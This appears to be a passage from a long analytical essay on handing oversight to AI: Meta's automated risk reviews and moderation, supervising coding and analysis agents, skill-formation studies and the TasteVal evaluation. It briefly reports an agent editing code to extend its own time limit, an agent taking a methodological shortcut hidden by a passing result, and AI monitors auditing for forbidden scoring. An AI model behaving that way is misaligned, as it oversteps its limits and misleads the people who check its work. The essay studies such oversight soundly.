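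AI could provide some of the explanations. Some of the customer support agents seem to have learned from their AI assistant. But an auditor has to learn to doubt plausible answers, and an AI tutor that is nearly always right gives little practice in doing so.

Catalini and colleagues expect AI-driven "synthetic practice" to help people master skills sooner. An audit firm could build exercises from old audits, and juniors could see more frauds in a month than most auditors see in years. Such exercises are less effective at teaching juniors to notice that a finance director has become evasive, or to keep asking questions when a client is angry and the deadline is tomorrow. No published study appears to show that auditors trained this way later judge real audits as well as those who learned by doing routine checks.

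The FRC also describes some British firms that now look for curiosity and a willingness to question when hiring, partly to counter overreliance on automated output. This may help, but a curious junior who has never seen normal invoices still has little to compare unusual ones with.

Firms also have to pay for these remedies. Juniors used to learn during hours that the firm billed to clients, but a firm can't bill a client for a training exercise. It may also lose the people it trains to a competitor, and the FRC reports elevated attrition among experienced staff. Firms may therefore provide too little practice even if they know it works. They may also have fewer senior people to teach juniors. Botic says that senior partners often leave soon after private equity investors buy into a firm, and by January 2026 such investors had bought into 12 of the 25 largest American firms. If auditors'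 judgment declines over the next decade, it may therefore be hard to tell how much AI contributed.

Firms could start collecting better evidence now by giving each new tool to some offices a year or two before others, recording how much checking each junior does by hand, and later asking everyone to review the same old files without the tool. The files should include errors that the tool misses. Differences after six months would mostly show who had learned to use the software, so firms would have to repeat the test when the juniors become managers and, where possible, include those who have left.

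## Meta: deciding which reviews are routine

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, can now release a new feature to users before any risk reviewer has looked at it. In an audit, by contrast, a person still signs the result even if software chose which sales to examine. Meta has also given language models much of its content moderation, which involves deciding which posts, ads and accounts break its rules. The company says that people keep the difficult decisions in both kinds of review, but this can be true only if the difficult cases reach them.

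### How people reviewed launches

Staff used to check nearly every change to Meta's products for risks. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that reviewers asked whether a feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. A product team couldn't release the feature until reviewers approved it. Meta's job advertisement for a *Privacy Program Manager, AI Product* describes a reviewer who works with legal, public policy, marketing and security teams to identify problems and agree on solutions.

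Meta had to conduct the privacy reviews. In 2019 the US government accused the company, then named Facebook, of violating a 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) therefore requires a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before launch, and a record of the decision. If the risk is material, the company must also write a report that lists any known safeguards it did not adopt and explains why. The order's examples of material risk include products for minors and products that use health, financial or biometric information.

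The order doesn't specify whether a person has to conduct the review. Its privacy programme covers only risks to users' information, so it doesn't require Meta to review a launch for harms such as the spread of falsehoods.

Human reviewers set an imperfect standard. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the independent assessor who checks Meta's compliance had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The public version of the FTC's case was heavily redacted (WSGR Data Advisor, 2023), so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers had missed risks. Meta replied in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) that the assessment covered only the programme's first six months and found the programme "appropriately comprehensive".

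The number of reviews was also growing. Meta reviewed an average of 1,200 products and features a month in 2023. By January 2025, Meta (2025) put the figure at 1,400, now including data practices. Meta's *Privacy progress update* gives 1,800. Some of the increase may come from counting more kinds of change. But the same staff handling 50 percent more cases would have a third less time for each, so leaving every review to people could have made the reviews worse too.

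### The questionnaire and the instant decision

In May 2025, Allyn and Bond reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and, in most cases, receive an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system, which would identify risks and list requirements for addressing them. The team itself would verify that it had met the requirements before launching. People would still review some projects, such as those involving new risks, but no longer by default. According to NPR, product teams would decide when to ask for a human review.

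Meta responded that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. When Fortune (2025) asked about the details NPR reported, Meta neither confirmed nor denied them.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, objected to the report in an online discussion with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sherman said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta" but confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. The dispute is largely about who makes a decision when software applies a rule that a person wrote. According to Sherman, staff had examined their decisions and worked out which parts they could write down beforehand, such as rules for deleting data.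 People would handle issues that the software flagged or that the rules didn't cover.

This is close to Agrawal and colleagues' view that an organisation can automate a whole decision by settling beforehand what it should do in each situation. The approach is reasonable for data deletion. Canale's simulated project reviews also suggest that ordinary software can apply written rules very reliably, but that software received neatly organised facts, while Meta's system has to work from a team's description of something new.

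Sherman said the process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. "Low-risk" therefore seems to describe individual decisions, not whole subjects. A change to a teenager's account could count as low-risk if it resembled earlier changes closely enough.

### Fewer reviewers

In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk and privacy teams. Michel Protti, its chief privacy and compliance officer for products, told staff in a memo that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push*, which cites the New York Times, quotes the memo but gives no figures to support this. It says people would still review high-risk or novel products, while AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit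 later.

*Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, a post on the compliance blog Radical Compliance, points out that the published parts of the memo mention automation but not AI, and that Meta had hired very quickly in the early 2020s. The cuts are therefore poor evidence that AI can do the reviewers' work. They seem to have affected the teams responsible for complying with Meta's $5 billion FTC settlement. Meta still needs people with the same expertise to judge difficult launches and audit the easy ones.

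Protti gave Meta's fullest public account of the system in March 2026, in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. Experts used to spend hours gathering information and completing forms before a review could start. AI now fills in some of the documents, finds the requirements that apply, and scans proposals and code for problems while engineers are still working. Protti writes that AI usually does a first pass, with experts "double checking for accuracy", and that Meta wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default".

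Protti doesn't say whether experts double-check every launch or only some, or whether they do so before release. If they check every launch beforehand, people still review everything, though they may lack context because they didn't gather the information themselves. If they check a few afterwards, most launches depend on the software's decision. The plan that NPR reported and the October account both suggest the second arrangement for low-risk work.

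Unlike a single human review, software can also keep checking a product after launch and compare a feature with hundreds of data protection laws. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that automated flagging could reduce duplicated effort but that people needed to check the systems.

### Language models in content moderation

Meta has used AI for years to detect spam and abuse, and has paid people at companies such as Accenture to review posts, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By May 2025 it was also using language models to remove some posts from human review when it was "highly confident" they didn't break its rules. Meta said this freed reviewers to concentrate on posts more likely to break the rules.

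Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside moderators. It said the new systems were better suited to "repetitive reviews of graphic content" and to areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders constantly change their tactics. It said people would still play a key role in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

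Meta gives AI some work that isn't routine, such as spotting scams that look different every week, because it thinks AI does it better. People keep decisions with serious consequences, whether or not they are difficult, so the split is not between routine work and judgment. When AI disables an account, a person may see the case only if the owner appeals.

In June 2026, the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests at Meta. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, writes that Meta aimed to automate at least 90 percent of requests in some categories of violation by the end of the year. Other accounts of the same report differ. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says Meta had already replaced reviewers for half of the requests in 2025.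 Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies the 90 percent figure to nearly all content, while the article's headline applies it to staff.

The Decoder adds that Meta trains the models on human reviewers' past decisions. The models can therefore learn skills that reviewers never wrote down, as the customer support assistant seems to have done, but also the reviewers' habitual mistakes.

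In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess". *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises their complaints that the systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that broke no rules. Some teams had shrunk by a third or a half. Users found it harder to reach someone who could correct a mistake, even if they knew somebody at Meta.

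These employees could see problems that outsiders can't, but they were describing cases they had noticed, and some may have feared for their own jobs. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a bdnews24.com summary of the Guardian's report, also gives counts from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. But it may have received more reports because more people had heard of it, and the counts don't show how many takedowns were mistakes or whether a language model made the decisions.

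The same caution applies to a better-known mistake. In October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the American protest movement No Kings for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta blamed automated network security systems, which had detected a software tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts. If so, the suspension was a failure of automation but not of the language models that review posts.

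### What 13 percent fewer mistakes could hide

Meta tells its critics that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 percent more violations. If the tests were sound, Meta has a good reason to use them, because keeping people in charge of every decision would cause more mistakes and leave more violations online.

But the figures are relative. If people got 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, the models got 87 wrong, but if people got only 10 wrong, the models got about 9. Meta's statement doesn't include either error rate, the number of decisions tested, or results by language, country or kind of violation.

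An average can improve while an important group does worse. Suppose people make mistakes equally often in all languages, and that 90 percent of decisions concern posts in widely used languages. If the models make 20 percent fewer mistakes on those posts but 50 percent more on the rest, the total is:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87

That is 13 percent fewer mistakes overall. The numbers are invented, but they show that Meta's figure and the employees' complaints about other languages could both be accurate. The smaller flight strips caused a similar problem, with nearly all the harm in flights that weren't on radar.

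Meta's earlier results also suggest that AI performance varies a lot between categories of violation. In tests on sexual solicitation, AI found twice as many violations as the review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. If the later average included this category and the improvement held, the models must have done worse in other categories. However, the tests may have covered different systems.

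It also matters who the people were and who decided they were wrong. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the model only once it consistently does better than current methods. A "mistake" may therefore mean a disagreement with an experienced reviewer. This standard is sensible for clear violations but less reliable for satire or political slogans, on which experienced reviewers may disagree.

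The averages don't show how serious the mistakes are or whether they occur together. Thousands of reviewers who misunderstand slang will do so in different ways, but a single model may remove the same harmless phrase everywhere within hours. The model could make fewer mistakes overall and still do much more harm to one group of users.

Meta says it monitors accuracy continuously after deployment and publishes enforcement data. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, co-chairs of the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its content decisions, welcome the possible benefits but call for regular audits of actual performance, independent oversight, and published test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

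### Sorting is also a judgment

Anyone who decides that a launch doesn't need a risk review has to judge its risks without having reviewed it. In Meta's process, several people contribute to that judgment. The staff who write the questionnaire choose what to ask, and those who write the rules decide which answers count as low-risk. The product team then decides how to describe its work and whether to request a manual review. They may all do this carefully without anyone looking for dangers the questionnaire doesn't mention.

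The Swedish breast screening trial had a safer starting point, because its AI sorted the scans themselves and a radiologist still read every one. Meta's questionnaire relies on what a team says about its own product. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't reward them for prioritizing privacy. He said some past self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta now says privacy is a core part of how it evaluates engineering teams. That may help, but NPR reported that Meta also judges product teams on how quickly they launch.

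A team can mislead the software without being dishonest. Suppose the questionnaire asks whether a feature collects users' locations. The team might answer no because the feature records only the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks, even though those names could reveal where a user is. A reviewer who asked how the feature worked might notice this.

In other cases, software could detect problems that a reviewer would miss. Messenger Kids, Meta's messaging app for children, was supposed to let them talk only to contacts their parents had approved. In 2019 the company disclosed that coding errors had sometimes let children communicate with unapproved friends of those contacts in group chats and video calls. A team could have described the rule correctly in a questionnaire or to a human reviewer without anyone learning that the code didn't follow it. An automated test of the app might have found the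 errors.

*Privacy Review for Non-Maniacs* (Cohn-Gordon and Fonarov, 2026) makes this case from inside Meta. It compares traditional privacy reviews to asking programmers to fill in a questionnaire about whether their code passes its tests, then having somebody inspect screenshots, and argues that it makes more sense to run the tests. About half of Meta's roughly 500 privacy requirements now rely on automated verifiers, which can check, for example, that the company is able to delete all the relevant data.

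Verifiers make the system less dependent on a team's description, but they can check only requirements that somebody has written. For new products that the existing requirements may not cover, Meta says it sends critical decisions to senior experts, then turns their decisions into requirements for future launches. One good judgment can then protect many later products. But Meta has to recognise when a product is new in a way that matters, and a feature that combines two familiar functions may create a danger that neither had alone. Meta also needs senior experts, and there may be fewer of them in future if people used to gain that expertise by doing the reviews that software now does.

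### How many risks sorting can lose

An illustration with invented numbers shows why good reviewers can't make up for bad sorting. Of 1,000 launches, 20 carry serious risks. The sorter classes 10 percent of those 20 as routine, so two launches pass with no human review, however good the reviewers are. (The automatic requirements might still deal with the risks in those two, but here they don't.)

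Suppose that 20 of 1,000 launches each carry a serious risk, and that reviewers who examined all 1,000 found 16 of those risks, or 80 percent. After the change, they examine far fewer launches, including 18 of the 20 risky ones. To find 16 risks again, they must detect 89 percent of those they see. They may manage this because they have more time for each launch.

| Serious risks classed as routine | Risky launches that reach reviewers | Share reviewers must detect to find 16 |
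|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 84% |
| 10% | 18 | 89% |
| 20% | 16 | 100% |
| 30% | 14 | Impossible |

In general, if reviewers used to find a share r of the serious risks and the sorter now misclassifies a share s of them as routine, the split improves on the old system only if reviewers find more than r/(1 − s) of the serious risks they still see. This is easier to achieve if the old reviews were poor. For example, if reviewers used to rush through everything and find only half the serious risks, and the sorter misclassified 20 percent, they would need to find more than 62.5 percent of the rest.

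Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of the sorter. If it makes no other mistakes in the example, it classifies 998 of 1,000 launches correctly, or 99.8 percent. But a sorter that called every launch routine would be 98 percent accurate and miss all 20 serious risks.

A company can miss fewer of the launches that need judgment by sending more launches to people, but this creates more work. It can also have a person review cases where a mistake would have serious consequences, even if they look easy. Meta did this during Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, after President Lula's campaign accused it of restricting his reach. According to Wallace, Meta told the electoral court that if its software restricted a presidential campaign's advertising account, a person would check the decision within two hours. That rule doesn't depend on the software detecting its own mistakes, but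 it protects only accounts that somebody has already identified as important.

### Auditing the launches that nobody reviewed

Reviewers can't find launches that were wrongly classed as routine, because those launches aren't sent to them. A company could wait for complaints, leaks or lawsuits, but some harms stay hidden and the rest come to light too late. Errors in content moderation are easier to catch because users can appeal removals and report posts that the software left up, whereas few users would know that a product had missed a review it needed.

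The remedy is to pick cleared launches at random and have experts review them fully. A company that audits only launches that look suspicious will learn little about those that look safe. The experts also need to examine the product and question the team, because if they only reread the questionnaire, they will probably believe the same wrong answers.

Audits have to be large because serious errors are rare. Suppose the sorter in the example clears 900 of the 1,000 launches, including the two risky ones. Experts who audit 100 of the 900 have only a 21 percent chance of picking either risky launch.

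Audits could reveal more at Meta's scale. If Meta reviews 1,800 launches a month and clears 90 percent without human review, it clears 19,440 a year that way. With the same invented error rates, about 43 of those would carry serious risks. An audit of 1,300 a year, or 25 a week, would include about three of them on average and have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. A smaller audit could be falsely reassuring. If experts checked 300 and found nothing wrong, as many as 1 percent of the cleared launches, or about 190 a year, could still be serious errors.

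Meta could learn more from the same auditing effort by auditing a larger share of launches in areas such as youth safety, then adjusting for this when it estimates the overall error rate. It could also include a few old launches with known serious risks in the audits, to find out how often auditors miss those risks. Auditing before release would also protect users, but it would delay the audited launches.

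Meta told NPR that it audits the automated decisions on projects that people don't assess. In the October 2025 account, people also audit low-risk updates afterwards, and Protti mentions ongoing oversight by experts. Meta hasn't published how many launches it audits, how it chooses them, how often the auditors disagree with the software, or what happens when they do.

Under the FTC order, one outsider, the independent assessor, could check whether the software sorts launches correctly. Every quarter, Meta must give the assessor a list of all its privacy decisions, including those on launches without a material risk, and the assessor could test a random sample from it. The assessor must report to the FTC every two years, identify the evidence behind each finding, and not rely primarily on what Meta's management says. But Meta selects the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, and the order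 doesn't require such a sample or make the reports public. The assessments also concern privacy, so they wouldn't show how often the software wrongly clears a feature that spreads falsehoods.

Meta may also be able to compare its automated reviews with human ones. According to an internal announcement that NPR saw, Meta's headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions about products and user data in the European Union. If staff there still review launches by hand, Meta could check how often they find serious risks in features that the automated process has cleared elsewhere. It would have to set aside objections that apply only under European law. The remaining disagreements would show which risks were missed by the software and which by the human reviewers.

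## Supervising AI agents that write code and run analyses

Meta uses software to review what people have made, but when an AI agent makes something, somebody has to review the agent's work. An agent receives a goal in ordinary language, plans how to reach it, and carries out the plan with tools such as a web browser, a database or a computer that runs code. People use agents to write programs and analyse experiments, and often see only the finished result and a long record of how the agent produced it.

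### Approving, watching and reading afterwards

A user can supervise an agent before, during and after its work. Beforehand, the user can give it instructions and limit which files it may open. During the run, the user can watch what it does, interrupt it, and approve or refuse risky actions it asks to take, such as deleting a file. Afterwards, the user can check the output and read the record of the run. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, calls these practices steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing.

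When OpenAI announced an agent for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask permission before "actions of consequence". Passi and Singh reply that users can't decide well unless they know what the agent has done so far and what it tends to get wrong. The developers they observed put more effort into letting users step in than into helping them understand, partly because a permission request is easier to build than a clear account of the agent's work.

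A high approval rate doesn't show that supervision is working. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a day, two of which would do harm. Reading each one for 20 seconds would take more than an hour. A careful user who refuses only the two harmful requests approves 99 percent, while a user who agrees to everything without reading approves 100 percent. The rates are almost the same, although the first user stopped all the harm and the second stopped none. A developer would learn more by planting a few bad requests in a test environment and checking whether users refuse them.

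Reading the record of the agents' work afterwards takes time too. Passi and Singh describe how five agents in a system called Magentic-One exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages came to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

AI can read such a record much faster, and some researchers now have it do most of the supervising. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI plans experiments. One AI, the Researcher, described each experiment, and another, the Coder, wrote the code and ran it. A monitoring AI read every description before the Coder saw it, and another read every report before the Researcher did. During a run, the Researcher could ask another AI about the Coder's progress. Afterwards, an auditor built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 searched the transcripts and logs for scores that the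 Researcher or Coder had obtained in a forbidden way. People confirmed or rejected each flag, and also reviewed the Researchers' records to check that the Researchers had kept to their limits.

AI therefore took part in approval, monitoring and later review. Deciding which submissions to flag is a sorting decision like the one at Meta, with the same risk of missing problems. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from Opus 5.5 or three other leading models. Jaffe and Sherburn plausibly credit careful prompts and task design. But when Opus 5.5 audits its own work, it may also miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Using an auditor from another developer, or having a person read a random sample of unflagged runs, would help rule this out.

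### The right average from one fly

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on ordinary laboratory tasks. The team writes a task, runs the agents, and examines their outputs and records.

One task used video of fruit flies near a small light. Tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare the flies' movement with the light on and off. Under the laboratory's standard, the agent should have calculated the averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group. The agent's file was tidy, and its values were close enough to the correct ones to pass.

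When the team read the steps, they found the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average. The verdict was "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

An agent's method matters even when its answer is right. In an invented example, five flies move at speeds of 10, 14, 15, 16 and 20, for an average of 15. An agent that looks only at the third fly also reports 15. In the next experiment the speeds are 10, 14, 15, 26 and 35, so the average rises to 20, but the agent still reports 15. With only one fly, it also can't tell whether the light affected most of the flies or just a few.

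To see the problem, the reviewer had to know how the laboratory averages its data and why it keeps the flies separate. They also had to check the agent's steps even though its answer was correct, which a busy person has little reason to do. But once someone has found this shortcut, a programmer can write a test that gives the agent several sets of flies that differ widely.

### Labels one frame out

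In another task, the agent has to label moments in a fly's walk as stance, when a leg is on the ground, or swing, when it is moving through the air. The agent calculates the leg's speed from its position, smooths out the noise, and can then label the leg as swinging whenever the speed is above a threshold. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking. Flies also move their legs to groom themselves, so the agent has to match the speeds with a second file that shows when the fly was walking.

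The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, first checked a plot of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong earlier. But Ryo described an error that such a plot can fail to show. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting can attach every label to the neighbouring frame. The code runs without errors and the plots still look plausible.

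Shifting the labels by one frame does more damage when movements are short. If a leg swings for 5 frames and then stands for 10, the shift mislabels two of every 15 frames, or 13 percent. The total time in swing and stance stays the same, so a summary table would look right.

A reviewer here needs to understand both programming and fly behavior, because a biologist who has never programmed might not think to ask how each file counts its frames, and a programmer who knows nothing about flies might accept labels for a fly that was grooming. Ryo's plot was useful because it showed something about walking flies that the agent could easily leave out of its report.

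The fieldwork shows that such failures can get past a check of the output, but not how often they do. The team was also looking for faults and, unlike most people who use an agent, had a correct answer to compare against. The fieldwork can't show whether Ryo could have learned what to look for without having done this kind of analysis by hand.

### Delegating discretion as well as action

Passi and Singh argue that people who use agents delegate discretion as well as action. A seatbelt or a sensor performs an action that its designers chose, while an agent also decides what procedure to follow and may change it during the run. When Sakana AI tested an agent for scientific research in 2024, some experiments exceeded their time limit. The agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster.

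The distinction is not quite so sharp, because a navigation app also chooses between routes. But the app's designers decided beforehand how it would choose, whereas an agent can invent a procedure that nobody has considered. This is a serious problem for the usual split between routine work and judgment. "Average the flies' speeds" looks like a routine step, but the agent still had to decide how to average them, and the scientists learned of that decision only by reading the steps.

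Users can reduce the agent's discretion by giving it more detailed instructions. The biologists debated how detailed their prompt should be. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would succeed mainly by following the scientists' plan. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run.

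Outside a test, a user may want to include the solution in the instructions. But the user then has to anticipate the important decisions, which takes time and knowledge of the work. For example, a scientist would have to think of warning the agent not to use one fly to represent the whole group, and few people would expect the agent to try that.

Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also want employers to give supervisors enough time, and the authority to stop an agent. These proposals are sensible, but the fieldwork didn't test them. Passi and Singh also claim that people will always have to oversee agents, because agents will always fail sometimes. That is a reason to have oversight, but it doesn't show that people must do it. They also warn that an agent's explanation of its own reasoning can be incomplete or wrong. That is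 a good reason not to let the agent audit itself, but a separate AI that reads the record of the agent's actions might still have found the missing flies.

### Programmers who learned with an AI assistant

A person who reviews an agent's code has to understand it, and most programmers learned to understand code partly by writing it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when AI helps write the code. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

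The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. All could read instructions and search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everybody then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors, explain what code did, and answer questions about concepts, but not write code.

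Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent. The difference in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. However, everyone with AI completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

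The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on reading code. During the tasks, the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned by fixing their own errors, some of which required them to understand how Trio works. If so, the assistant removed the part of the work that taught people to find errors.

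Scores also varied a lot with how people used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
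| Began with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who asked for explanations did about as well as those without AI, or better. Typing out the AI's code by hand made no notable difference compared with pasting it, so effort spent understanding the code seems to matter more than effort spent typing it. But the groups are tiny, and because people chose how to use the assistant, those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers or more interested in Trio.

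Other experiments have found different average effects of AI on later unaided performance, but in these experiments people who asked for explanations or hints did better than those who asked for finished work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Participants who asked it to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI harmed later unaided performance, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

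Shen and Tamkin's experiment is evidence of training loss in oversight. People who had just learned the Trio library with AI were worse at finding errors in code that used it, which is a large part of reviewing. This result also fits Trammell's idea that doing one task improves performance at another. But nobody in the experiment reviewed a complete program, and the quiz came only minutes after the tasks. Tom Smykowski, a critic quoted by InfoQ (2026), points out that the experiment measures learning something new, not programming in general. A programmer who has used Trio for years might still review an agent's code well.

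The experiment also can't measure context loss, because that would require programmers who already know the library. Some would write part of a program while others received the same part from an agent, and both groups would then look for faults planted in the rest. If those who wrote the part themselves found more faults, writing it would have given them useful context as well as practice. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less of the user. That is likely for people who simply accept the result, but an agent also leaves users more time to ask how the code works.

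### An AI that chooses experiments

If writing code is the routine part of research, the judgment is in deciding what to try next and what the results mean. TasteVal was designed to measure that judgment separately. Each of its eight tasks, such as selecting data to train a language model, produced a numerical score. The Researcher couldn't see the Coder's code and had 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, to get the best score it could.

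Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same Coder and the same amount of computing. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and the best attempt became the standard. The researchers then compared how much computing the model and the expert needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

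If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score, a model with a multiplier of 2.3 would reach it in about 17. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 on seven of the eight tasks and refused the other. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between tasks. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

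Opus 5.5 had no stated rule for choosing which experiment to run next, yet it made those decisions more efficiently than experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Another AI did the coding, which the usual split between routine work and judgment would assign to machines. This is strong evidence against the assumption that judgment will stay with people because machines can't do it.

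The study tested whether judgment and routine work can be separated, though it did so with an AI. Claude Opus 4.8 did the tasks once as the Researcher, with a separate Coder, and once alone, writing the code and reading the logs itself. Its multiplier was 0.84 with the Coder and 0.80 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Keeping the model away from the code did no measurable harm, but the data can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

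Nobody ran the same comparison with people. The human experts also had to work through the Coder, and some might have noticed more if they had written the code and watched it fail. If people depend on doing this themselves more than AI does, TasteVal understates what experts can do when they work as usual. Its results would still be relevant to organisations that plan to leave people with only the judgment, because the experts worked under the same restriction.

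The experts were better at one important kind of judgment, telling a real improvement from chance. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest people began by measuring how much a score varied when nothing important had changed. They later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to measure it. A reviewer who can't tell a real difference from chance will approve many worthless results. But an organisation could require every agent to repeat its experiments, so this weakness may not be a reason to keep people doing the work for long.

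### Work without a clear score

TasteVal gave the Researcher a fast and reliable measure of success. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with better models.

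Jaffe and Sherburn looked for a similar gap by withholding the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the experts had done those tasks with the scores available. But if losing the score does halve a model's multiplier, and the recent trend continues, about three months of progress would make up for it.

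TasteVal also didn't test whether AI can choose a problem worth solving, which is harder to score. *rTaste* (2026) examined the small experiments that leading models propose after reading a recent paper. GPT-6 Astra more often proposed something that wasn't obvious and set stricter tests for its experiments, which passed less often. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed closer to the paper, and its experiments passed more often. Which is the better researcher depends on how much one values a surprising idea that may fail. The study didn't include human researchers, so it can't show that people choose better.

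Oversight includes both routine work and judgment. It is easy to verify that a program passes its tests, but not that they are the right tests. The fly analysis passed the first check but failed the second. Some judgment becomes routine when a laboratory turns its standards into written rules, as Meta does with its experts' decisions.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that people should move from producing work to judgment, verification and oversight, though they acknowledge that this move is barely visible so far in labour market data. In TasteVal, AI also did much of the verification, which suggests some caution about moving people into that role. People chose the problems and decided what counted as cheating, such as training a model on the data reserved for checking it. Rachel's team made the same kind of decision when it debated its prompts.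 AI might learn to predict these decisions too, but people may still want to make them, because these decisions determine what the work is for.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has given some of its oversight to outsiders who work alongside its staff. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic says that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. It therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions, and hopes to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

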